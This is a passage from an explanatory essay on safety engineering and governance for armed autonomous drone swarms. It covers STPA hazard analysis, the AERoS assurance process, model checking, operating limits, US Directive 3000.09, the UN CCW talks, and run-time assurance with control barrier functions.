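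Whether analysts spot the risk of a divided swarm depends largely on how they draw the diagram. If all twelve drones share one box, "hold fire" either reaches the box or doesn't, so the analysis leaves out cases where only some drones receive the order. If each drone has its own box, there are $2^{12}$, or 4,096, combinations of drones that did and did not receive it. In a doctoral thesis at MIT, Kopeikin (2024) extended STPA to cover unsafe combinations of actions by several controllers, including gaps, overlaps and mismatches in their authority. An algorithm groups the combinations at an abstract level to limit their number. Applied to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, the extended method revealed causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

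Leveson and Thomas also point out that a control structure does not usually show physical relationships, such as the distance between components. This hardly matters for a brake system, but in a swarm, distance largely determines which drones react to which, as it does for the particles in the Vicsek model. STPA is therefore probably better at finding problems between the operator and the swarm than problems among the drones.

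### Military uses, and how STPA compares with older analyses

Published military uses of STPA include a 2006 assessment of the US ballistic missile defence system, cited in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025). *A Structured and Comprehensive Air Vehicle Risk Assessment* (2022) reports that Bell combined STPA with the Pentagon's standard safety practice on a US Army scout helicopter. In *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design* (2024), Pennington used a version of STPA extended for coordination to study AI-controlled wingmen in air combat.

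The closest published case to the "hold fire" example is *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021), a US Army-funded analysis of one operator supervising many drones. In the system it models, software proposes plans and the operator approves or rejects them. The paper cites early studies in which one person could directly control only four or five vehicles but could supervise about twelve. The analysis produced 130 causal scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers.

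Several of the scenarios concern delay. A routine plan may become urgent while it awaits approval, without the operator being alerted. The software may revise a plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing any version. Interference may also delay an approval until the plan no longer suits the situation. All three can happen without any part failing. Johnson and colleagues argue that simulation alone would miss problems like these, because it reveals only what somebody is specifically testing.

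Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, studied trainee operators of Valkyrie, a military reconnaissance swarm at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The trainees alternated between directing the mission and looking after the aircraft, with up to three drones in the air. Some could not tell whether an instruction from their partner was an order or a suggestion, particularly when swapping roles. Alerts such as "new detection" were so frequent that trainees missed cues. They were also unsure which sensors the drones would prioritise and whether a drone would continue an assigned task.

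Any of these could make a "hold fire" order fail. But Stensrud and colleagues analysed sessions, mainly two flown on a single day in February 2024, in which observers had already recorded the problems. Their study is good evidence that STPA helps engineers organise known problems and turn them into design changes, but much weaker evidence that it predicts problems nobody has seen.

A fairer test is to give the same system to two teams. Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues (2016), in *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*, applied STPA to the cockpit warning system of the UH-60MU, a version of the Army's Black Hawk helicopter, and compared their results with an independent analysis by traditional methods. They found all the causes on the traditional list, as well as others involving design flaws, human behaviour and bad interactions between components. Yoo and colleagues report that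 the traditional analysis covered only component failures and mostly left people out, except to assume that they would cope with some of the failures. It also rated a loss of communications as marginal in severity, although lost communications contributed significantly to the friendly-fire shootdown of two US Army helicopters in 1994.

Leveson and Thomas go further and write that in every comparison STPA has found everything the older methods found and many more scenarios, at much lower cost. Leveson is also a co-author of the Black Hawk study, and much of the supporting evidence comes from people who develop or teach the method. Abrecht and colleagues covered only the electrical and flight-control parts of the warning system because they lacked the resources to do more. Comparing two lists of causes also can't show how many are missing from both. Still, it is easy to believe that STPA finds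 more, because an analysis built on failures can't represent an accident in which nothing fails.

STPA has its own limitations. *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (2023) notes that it offers little help in assigning probabilities to hazards, so a one-in-ten event and a one-in-a-billion event can look alike. For complex systems, STPA can also produce a few thousand requirements, and *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) reports a lack of frameworks for deciding which matter most. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they trace to. That works for an airliner's brakes, where some results concern deaths and others customer satisfaction, but it is less useful for an armed swarm, where a large share of the results will trace to deaths.

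The search for causes also depends heavily on the analyst. The four types of unsafe command may be complete, but there is no proof that a list of their causes is. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposed a more formal structure for this last step, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to help reviewers spot gaps.

### From one robot's fault to a swarm's hazard

STPA produces requirements but not evidence that a swarm meets them. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration between the universities of Bristol and York, sets out a process that runs from hazards to deployment. It adapts AMLAS, York's 2021 guidance for assuring machine-learning components trained on a fixed set of labelled examples. AMLAS has six stages, and at each one engineers gather safety evidence alongside the development work rather than after it. AERoS keeps these stages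 but treats emergence, instead of learning, as what makes safety difficult to assure.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | Hazards, and descriptions of the robots, their surroundings and the group behaviour that designers want | Safety requirements for the swarm as a whole |
| 2. Safety requirements | The swarm's requirements from scoping | Measurable limits, which an expert reviews and engineers try out in simulation |
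| 3. Data | The measurable limits | Test environments, things to measure, and a statement of what each robot can sense and store |
| 4. Behaviour | The limits and test environments | Rules for the single robot that give the wanted group behaviour |
| 5. Verification | The rules and the limits | A log of which limits the swarm meets |
| 6. Deployment | The verified rules and the real robots | Trial results, and a log of expected differences between testing and service |

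Each stage also contributes a piece of the eventual safety case, and engineers return to an earlier stage when they find a problem.

The running example is a public cloakroom where small robots collect, store and return jackets. One hazard is that the robots block an important route. Abeywickrama and colleagues trace such hazards from a fault in one robot, through its neighbours, to the swarm. If a wheel motor fails, for example, a robot may stop in a narrow aisle. Robots behind it detect an obstacle and turn into the path of others, which also turn aside. Soon a dozen working robots are blocking a door. The original fault was harmless, and the hazard exists only at the level of the group. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that real sequences are seldom this tidy and can be hard to separate into causes and effects.

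So most of the limits apply to the whole swarm. It must have fewer than one high-impact collision (above 0.5 metres per second) in a day of faultless operation, and fewer than two in a day with faults. At any time, fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary (unmoved for more than ten seconds) outside the delivery area. Other limits protect bystanders more directly. For example, a robot within three metres of a member of the public must travel at less than 0.25 metres per second.

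The limit on stationary robots is clever because it describes a symptom, so engineers need to imagine only the result, not how it comes about. It would detect a jam whether the cause was a dead motor, a dropped coat or something nobody had considered. Engineers still have to choose the right symptom, though. This limit would miss drones circling a farmhouse, because they are never stationary, but a cap on the share of the swarm within 200 metres of any one point would detect them.

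Some of the limits are too precise for any test to check. One requires that high-impact collisions rise by less than 0.1% when communications fail completely in 10% of the robots. If a healthy swarm had one such collision a day, a 0.1% rise would mean one extra collision in a thousand days. That is nearly three years, too long to wait for a test result even for robots in a cloakroom. Statistics restrict the testing of weapons much more severely.

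### From the cloakroom to combat

Abeywickrama and colleagues describe events with 50 to 10,000 guests, but they tried out their requirements in a simulated copy of a four-metre by four-metre laboratory. They state that the process would suit any swarm, including an airborne one, but acknowledge that they left out robots that learn and had yet to publish a worked example of the whole process.

The same sequence of stages would probably work for a military swarm. An engineer could specify a maximum number of drones per object, a minimum coverage of the valley or a maximum delay before every drone obeys "hold fire", and then carry each requirement through the stages to a field trial. Specifying behaviour both with and without faults would also be valuable, since a swarm in combat will lose drones.

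The assumptions about the surroundings transfer much less well. The cloakroom floor must be dry and smooth, with no step higher than half a centimetre. The robots are allowed to work only where people carry devices that reveal their position to the swarm, and this is the only listed requirement that the team did not validate in simulation. Civilians in a war zone carry no such device, and a soldier who carried one would risk revealing their position to the enemy.

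Faults also differ in war. A limit that assumes communications failure in 10% of the robots suits radios that break down occasionally, but a jammer may cut off every drone at once, or only those nearest the target. An engineer can raise the assumed failure rate to 100%, but it is harder to predict which combination of faults an enemy would choose, and laboratory failure rates are not enough to predict it.

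### Checking every state of a swarm

The verification stage of AERoS lets engineers choose their methods. Simulation covers only the runs performed, whereas a model-checking program explores every state that a mathematical model can reach and determines whether any breaks a stated rule. If one does, the program produces a counterexample, a step-by-step path to the violation. Probabilistic model checkers also calculate how likely a violation is.

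Checking every state a swarm could be in becomes infeasible as robots are added, because the number of joint states grows exponentially. Computer scientists call this state explosion. Suppose a robot has 10 modes, such as searching, carrying and avoiding an obstacle. Two robots have 100 joint states, because each can be in any mode regardless of the other's, and 50 robots have $10^{50}$. A computer that checked a trillion states a second would need $10^{38}$ seconds, which is more than $10^{20}$ times the age of the universe. Schupp and colleagues cite earlier work in which probabilistic checking with a realistic model of each robot's controller was feasible only for swarms of fewer than four robots.

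Adding physical movement makes analysis harder, because position and speed vary continuously. Whether such a model can reach a given state is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. Schupp and colleagues therefore used tools that calculate a set of states guaranteed to include every state the model can reach within a time limit. If the set contains no forbidden state, the model is safe for that period. A forbidden state in the set may be a false alarm, because the set can also include states the model cannot reach.

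A cheaper way round the explosion is to stop tracking individual robots and record only how many are in each mode. With 50 interchangeable robots and 10 modes, the number of possible counts is

$$\binom{50+10-1}{10-1} = \binom{59}{9} \approx 1.26 \times 10^{10}$$

That is about 12.6 billion, which is still large but far more manageable than $10^{50}$. However, the model no longer shows which robot is doing what. It can show that three drones have missed "hold fire", but not that all three are behind the same hill beside a village, unless the engineer includes location in the mode, which makes the model bigger.

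### One fire exit, checked by several methods

Model checking is exhaustive but works on an abstract model of the swarm, hardware trials are realistic but few, and simulation falls between the two. Corroborative verification applies all three to the same requirement and compares the results. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried it on a version of the cloakroom with five robots in an arena 3.7 metres square. The robots wandered at random until they found one of three carriers, then lifted it and took it to a deposit area. They were never to enter a red zone in front of a fire exit, and only one at a time was allowed in the amber buffer around it.

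The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, which assumed perfect object detection, and 10 in a detailed one with friction, gravity and sensor noise. Each trial covered 200 seconds. They then used the results to build models for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. In the model of the robots' activity there were six modes: searching, picking up, dropping off, and avoiding an obstacle during each of these. From the simulation data the team calculated the share of robots in each mode over time, averaged it over the trials and sorted it into five bands. They put about 55 questions to PRISM, one of which was the probability that some robot enters the red zone within $T$ time steps:

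$$P_{=?}\,[\,F^{\le T}\ \textit{red zone}\,]$$

The symbol $F$ means "at some point in the future". Finally, they ran five trials with real robots, which they tracked with overhead cameras.

Every method showed that the swarm broke the fire exit rule, but the results differed on how badly. In the model from the simple simulator, PRISM produced a counterexample in which a robot was in the red zone by time step 11.

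| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

Engineers call this difference the reality gap. Abeywickrama and colleagues had expected some of it, because the robots move at random and small inaccuracies in a simulation accumulate. Chance may also account for part of it, since the comparison was between ten trials and five. The cameras sometimes lost track of robots underneath carriers, once for almost 23 seconds. But the simulation was wrong in the same direction on all three figures, and it understated the time with several robots in the buffer by a factor of four.

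The simulated and real swarms received the same verdict largely because of how the rule was worded. It barred the robots from the red zone entirely, so one second there counted the same as 73. If the rule had allowed more than one robot in the buffer for up to 20 seconds per trial, the simulated swarm would have passed on average and the real one would have failed. Most rules for a military swarm would have such thresholds, since a commander can tolerate some gaps in coverage and some delay in obeying an order.

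The violation was also easy to find. The robots apparently could not detect the exit, and robots that wander at random through a small room will eventually reach any part of it, so almost any method would have revealed the problem. The team proposes putting a Bluetooth beacon at the exit and programming the robots to avoid it. A swarm that breaks its rule once in ten thousand runs would be a harder test, and five hardware trials could provide very little evidence about such a rare failure.

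Agreement between methods is strongest as evidence when the methods can't share a mistake. Here the team built the formal models from simulation data, which they present as a strength because it keeps the models consistent with one another. But anything missing from the simulators was then also missing from the models PRISM checked. Only the trials with real robots could have exposed an error shared by both, and those ran for less than 17 minutes in total.

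The checking did reveal a problem that is hard to see in a single robot's program. In the simple simulation, the robots spent more time avoiding obstacles, including one another, than doing their jobs. The team feared that this could end in livelock, in which every machine keeps moving but none makes progress, and they plan to add random time limits to the avoidance behaviour. The farmhouse crowd is a similar problem. An engineer who used a model checker to measure how often the search drones were confirming a sighting instead of searching might find it without having thought of a tin roof, provided the simulation contained something for the drones to confirm.

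For weapons, the reality gap also applies to the human operators. Stensrud and colleagues trained Valkyrie operators on a simulator with the same control screen as the real swarm, but judged that it lacked the emotional stress, bad conditions and time pressure of live operations. They concluded that teamwork learned on the simulator would carry over only partly. The live flights were themselves part of a training course, with instructors present and no one shooting.

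### What the analyst leaves out

Model checking is exhaustive only over the states of the model, so if the model has no hot roof, a checker will miss the farmhouse crowd just as a simulation does. AERoS also depends on its environment description, in which somebody has to write down what the swarm will meet. STPA will include the roof if an analyst, wondering why the operator's feedback might be wrong, happens to think of warm buildings.

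Leveson and Thomas write that STPA can reveal "unknown unknowns" early in development. The Navy missile case suggests how. The people who wrote the software presumably knew that it could swap missiles, and the people who planned the test knew that the pilot would be aiming at a friendly aircraft. Putting both facts in one diagram might have stopped the test. Much of what engineers call unforeseen behaviour may be like this, with each piece known to someone but nobody responsible for putting the pieces together. STPA is an advance in handling that kind of surprise because it makes specialists fill in the same table.

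It helps less with facts unknown to everyone on the project, such as how a new sensor responds to a type of roof found only in the region of the next war. It helps least against an enemy, and Abeywickrama and colleagues name changing and possibly hostile surroundings as a central difficulty for future work on swarms with provable behaviour. Engineers can widen their search by reading accident reports, asking soldiers and paying colleagues to play the enemy. But when a team stops finding new hazards, none of these methods can show whether the swarm has no more or the team has run out of ideas. This uncertainty is a strong reason to restrict where, when and against what a swarm may act, so that it meets fewer unexamined conditions.

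## Setting limits on where, when and against what a system may act

A soldier could follow the order "search the valley and attack enemy vehicles" sensibly, but a swarm needs it broken down into conditions that software can apply. For the twelve search drones, now armed, a commander might set six limits (all figures are invented).

| Limit | Example | What the wording has to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
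| Area | A square of valley floor, 2 km on each side | Whether the drone, the target or the whole blast must be inside |
| Duration | 14:00 to 16:00 | Whether a munition released at 15:59 may land at 16:01 |
| Target type | Tracked armoured vehicles | What happens to an armoured ambulance on the same chassis |
| Number of engagements | Three | Whether the limit applies to each drone or to the swarm |
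| Environment | Daylight, no fog | What measures the fog |
| Communications | Contact with the operator in the past ten seconds | What a drone does in the eleventh |

The questions in the last column matter as much as the figures. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h covers 500 metres in 30 seconds. If a munition takes 30 seconds to arrive, a target just inside the square at release could be in a village outside it by the time the munition hits. Engineers could forbid attacks on anything within 500 metres of the edge, but that would leave the commander only one of the original four square kilometres.

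The engagement limit is just as easy to get wrong. A limit of three engagements per drone allows the swarm 36. A limit of three for the whole swarm requires the drones to signal one another when they fire, which they cannot do when hills block their radios. Arming only three drones, with one munition each, is wasteful but enforces the swarm-wide limit without radio contact.

None of the six limits would prevent a swarm from crowding around a farmhouse it had mistaken for a vehicle, but with the limits in place, the swarm could fire at most three munitions at the farmhouse.

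### How exposure grows with area and time

An illustrative calculation, again with invented figures, shows how much difference limits on area and time make. Suppose the swarm encounters three civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour and wrongly attacks 0.5% of them. The expected number of wrongful engagements is

$$E = \lambda A T p$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of encounters, $A$ the area, $T$ the time and $p$ the chance of a wrongful engagement per encounter. Over 4 square kilometres and 2 hours, the swarm meets 24 civilian vehicles and $E$ is 0.12, or about one wrongful engagement in every eight missions. Doubling both the area and the time gives 96 encounters and an $E$ of 0.48, four times as many.

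A commander who knows that the valley road is empty before dawn can lower $\lambda$ by moving the two-hour window to that time rather than shortening it.

If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is $1 - 0.995^{24}$, or 11%, on the smaller mission and 38% on the larger. But errors often share a cause, such as an unfamiliar type of truck or unusual lighting. Suppose instead that conditions on 5% of days cause the swarm's software to wrongly attack 10% of civilian vehicles, and that it makes no mistakes on other days. The average error rate is still 0.5%.

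| | 24 encounters | 96 encounters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected wrongful engagements, either case | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Chance of at least one, independent errors | 11% | 38% |
| Chance of at least one, shared cause | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Average number when any occur, independent errors | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Average number when any occur, shared cause | 2.6 | 9.6 |

If errors have a shared cause, the larger mission is hardly more likely to go wrong than the smaller one, but it produces many more mistaken engagements when it does. A limit on the number of engagements is most useful in this case. Leaving aside attacks on real targets, a limit of one engagement would cut the expected number of mistaken engagements on the larger mission from 0.48 to 0.38 if errors are independent, and to 0.05 if they have a shared cause.

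The 0.5% figure may also assume that the drones err independently. This swarm fires only after four drones have confirmed a target. If each drone mistakes 27% of civilian vehicles for military ones, and their errors are independent, all four will be wrong about the same vehicle about 0.5% of the time ($0.27^4$). If they have identical cameras and software and always make the same mistakes, the figure is 27%, and the expected number of wrongful engagements in the smaller mission rises from 0.12 to about 6.5. To bring it back to 0.12 by limiting only area and time, the commander would have to restrict the swarm to one square kilometre for about nine minutes.

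### The operational design domain

SAE International, which publishes vehicle standards, defines an automated driving system's operational design domain as the conditions in which the system is meant to function, including the place, weather, time of day and type of road. One car's domain might be mapped city streets without snow. When the car is about to leave its domain, it either signals a driver to take over or stops safely, depending on its level of automation.

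Operating limits are permissions, and they ought to fit inside the domain, which the system's design determines. If a commander sends the swarm out at night with cameras built for daylight, the drones can keep to every limit and still attack the wrong things.

The idea transfers less well from cars to war because an enemy can deliberately create the conditions that make a system stop. An enemy who learns that a swarm breaks off in smoke can light fires, just as a jammer could exploit the ten-second radio rule, so a strict limit gives the enemy an easy defence. Commanders who keep losing missions this way will want looser limits. Decoys and false navigation signals are more dangerous because they take the swarm outside its domain without its software detecting any change. An enemy can also park tanks among civilian traffic, which makes each encounter more likely to end in a mistake without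 changing any figure on the sheet.

Stopping is also less safe for a weapon than for a car. A drone that lands in a field may leave a working munition for the enemy to recover, and an air defence system that shuts down lets missiles through.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

In 2012, the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons. The latest publicly known version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must also have an interface they can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

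The directive requires developers to verify and validate hardware and software and to test the system realistically. The evidence must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. Testing must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", although the directive does not name a method. After software changes, testers must look for new operating states and check that critical safety features still work.

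The directive's central rule on limits is that a system must complete its engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. For example, if a tank leaves the permitted area, the drone pursuing it must break off or get input from the operator, and if the radio link is down, it can only break off.

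This rule requires a system to stay strictly within its limits but does not restrict how wide they are. A commander who intends a swarm to hunt tanks across a whole province for a month could satisfy it, though the law of war and the other requirements would still apply.

The directive counts jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, so designers have to account for an enemy's tricks. They must reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's objectives. The directive adds that this does not mean minimising risk by never engaging.

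How a commander words the target limit can change the weapon's legal category. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not, so a weapon sent against "the six tanks by the bridge" can be semi-autonomous, whereas one sent to find and attack any tank of a given model in the valley is autonomous. The directive covers only armed systems, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out, so it does not apply to the search drones until someone arms them.

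### Reviews, waivers and criticism

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering at the first and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment at the second. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to take it outside the original approval.

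Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the reviews, as are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against objects rather than people, and systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against objects. Defensive systems usually work in a small area for a short time, which helps to justify their exemption, but the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado had a similar role. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews for any weapon when there is an urgent military need.

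Human Rights Watch criticised these provisions in 2023. The waiver lets the Pentagon skip review when the pressure to field a weapon is greatest. The directive does not define an "appropriate" level of judgement or establish who decides. The phrase "sufficient confidence", which appears six times, replaced an earlier duty to "ensure" that systems were robust. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the review process works. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, and in 2023 an official would not comment on individual systems.

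The group's most basic objection is that the directive prohibits nothing, and the Pentagon agrees. Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, told reporters that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon and did not cover early laboratory work or field experiments, according to Breaking Defense.

The new definition of an unintended engagement includes unacceptable collateral damage, which weakens another of Human Rights Watch's complaints, that the definition covers only force against the wrong target and leaves out wider harm to civilians. The 2012 directive required designs to respect the commander's intentions about time, and the group welcomed the 2023 version's addition of area and other operating conditions.

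### The 2026 dispute over definitions

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so some of the 2023 requirements may no longer apply.

The order set off an argument over what counts as an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, while the important choices are moving into software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike. It proposes a definition that covers any software agent able to select and engage targets, whether it runs on a munition or directs a whole force. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need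 an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions over rewriting them completely.

The directive's existing wording arguably covers most targeting software already. It defines an operator as a person, so a target chosen by software is not one that an operator has selected, wherever the software runs. But a reviewer who treats each drone as the weapon may never examine the program that directs all twelve. An explicit reference to targeting software would help with this system-boundary problem. However, CSIS would extend the directive to any military software agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction, which could be too many programs for senior officials to review properly.

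CSIS wants the wider definition as part of a push to field autonomous systems faster, and warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Others in Washington worry more about the risks. Senator Ruben Gallego's office says he asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and what would protect civilians in countries that host US forces.

Some limits come from suppliers, and the Pentagon has tried to remove them. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took what the magazine called unprecedented coercive action against the company.

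### Limits in the Geneva talks

In 2023 the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the CCW GGE on LAWS) concluded that states should limit the types of target, the duration and the scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's December 2025 draft added a limit on the number of engagements. The purpose of the limits in the draft is to let the people responsible for a weapon anticipate and control its effects. The draft would also confine a weapon to a defined perimeter and require a way to deactivate it in time, or a mechanism such as self-destruction.

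Another clause in the draft would prohibit a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during operations. This would be hard to apply to a swarm whose drones constantly take over one another's sectors, because someone would have to decide which reassignments count as significant changes. The clause on the scale of operations sets no maximum area or duration. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a later version of the draft dated 5 June 2026.

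Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for tighter limits, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those too unpredictable for anyone to control their effects. It would restrict other autonomous weapons, for example by allowing them to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Limits on duration, area and scale would be tight enough for a person to exercise judgement over each specific attack. In the calculation above, this means bringing $\lambda$ close to zero instead of relying on a low $p$. These restrictions would also rule out many of the places where armies now fight. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, renewed the call for a ban on weapons that target people on 3 December.

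In November 2026, states turned down a quicker route to binding rules. Before that month's review conference of the CCW treaty, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that a compromise from Peru's ambassador allowed until 2028, with 15 negotiating days in each year. The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker agreement. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an international instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

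Jurist, a legal news service, reported that the United States favoured voluntary norms and that Russia argued that the existing law of war already governs these weapons. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so either the United States or Russia could block a negotiating mandate alone. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counts all 98 as supporters, but Jurist described the same states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so there may be fewer firm supporters.

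The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Activists quoted by the Associated Press accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

Existing law already requires attackers to take precautions, as opponents of a treaty rightly point out, and in practice this often means limiting area and time. But because the duty is general, each state decides for itself how small the area must be, and under Directive 3000.09 much can depend on what the commander intends. A treaty with common limits would narrow that discretion, but it would be hard to police. An area limit may be a line in a file that somebody can quickly change, so inspectors could not verify it the way they count missiles.

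### Limits that a machine can check

A drone can check some limits with its own instruments. Time is the easiest to check, since even a cheap clock drifts by only a few seconds a day and an enemy cannot tamper with it from outside unless the drone resets it from a radio signal. A drone can also count its munitions and measure the time since it last heard from the operator. Position is harder because an enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation signals, though a drone can compare them with its other sensors. Programmers can write each of these limits as a comparison between two numbers, so they are suitable for automatic enforcement.

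Software can only estimate target type, although on an order sheet it looks like the same sort of limit as place and time. A classifier might give an object a score of 0.93 for "tank", and the limit then depends on the threshold somebody chose and on how closely the valley resembles the training images. The check can therefore pass an object that is not a tank, as it did with the farmhouse roof.

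The law of war forbids attacks on anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, or who is too badly wounded to defend themselves. A camera might detect raised arms quite reliably, but a soldier may raise both arms to signal to a colleague, and a wounded soldier may be unable to raise either. Some fighters will fake surrender if they know it stops the drones. An observer has to work out what the person means from the situation, including what has just happened and what others nearby are doing. Judging whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage raises similar problems, because the advantage depends on a plan that the drone's sensors cannot observe.

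An operator watching through the camera could make these judgements if the link held and the swarm waited. At the UN talks, one delegation objected to draft wording that would have people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. According to a UN transcript, the delegation said this implied constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in practice. If the delegation is right, someone has to make the judgements before launch and express them as limits that a machine can check. For example, a commander who has established that a stretch of desert contains only enemy tanks can express that finding as coordinates and a deadline.

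The finding goes out of date as people move, which is a reason for short time limits even when few errors are expected. Restricting a weapon to vehicles does not remove the problem of surrender, because tanks have crews. If a crew stops, climbs out and walks away with raised hands, the tank may still meet every limit set for the weapon even though the crew are no longer lawful targets.

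## Enforcing the limits while the system operates

A drone flying at 30 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area must start braking well before it gets there, but its main software may be too complicated for anyone to be sure that it will. Run-time assurance adds a second, much simpler program to enforce the limit. The main controller proposes an action, and a monitor predicts where that action would lead. If the drone could still stay within its limits afterwards, the action goes ahead. If not, a simple controller that engineers have already proved safe takes over. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that the monitor works the same way whether the main controller is a neural network, a conventional program or a human pilot.

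### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of this design began as a way to upgrade industrial software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described the Simplex architecture, which lets operators install new control software in a running plant even if the new code has faults. Simplex does this by keeping a different, well-understood program ready to take over. The standard protection at the time was to run copies of one program on several computers and follow the majority, which doesn't help against a design error because every copy contains it. Majority voting also makes upgrades awkward, because new code has no effect until most of the copies run it, and by then a bug in it makes the plant fail.

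Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, later explained the principle with a sorting task. Bubble sort is slow, but engineers can prove it correct, while a faster program may be too complicated to prove. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or alter any, then checks the order in a single pass. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the system uses bubble sort instead. The output is correct even if the fast program has bugs, because every list has either passed the check or come from the proven program.

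Flight control is harder to check than sorting, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha proposes checking only whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft after the command. The Boeing 777, for example, normally flies on sophisticated software written for it but keeps simpler control laws from the 747 in reserve, and it is meant to stay within the conditions those older laws can handle.

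Engineers therefore don't have to verify the complex part fully, but they must verify everything around it. Sha requires that faults in the complex software not corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, that the simple controller always run on time, and that it work despite any fault the designers have allowed for. This work does not grow as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers need not repeat it after each change, a large advantage for learned controllers, which developers retrain often. But the proof covers only the limits that the monitor enforces. Even a perfect fence monitor does not prevent a drone inside the fence from attacking the wrong vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller rather than replace it.

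### Control barrier functions

A monitor has to react before the vehicle breaks a limit, so it needs a stricter test than whether the vehicle is currently within its limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. Engineers therefore define a safe set, which contains only states from which the vehicle can still avoid breaking a limit.

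They describe this set with a function $h(x)$, where $x$ is the state of the vehicle, such as its position and speed. The safe set consists of all states where

$$h(x) \ge 0$$

so $h$ measures the remaining safety margin. Every permitted action $u$ must then satisfy

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes. If the vehicle can always find an action that meets this condition, $h$ is a control barrier function.

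In words, the margin may shrink no faster than $\alpha$ times its current value. The main controller can do almost anything far inside the safe set but has less freedom near the edge, and at the edge itself, where $h$ is zero, the margin may not shrink at all. A vehicle that always obeys the condition has a margin of at least $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$ after $t$ seconds, which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the general theory, in which other increasing functions of $h$ can replace $\alpha h$.

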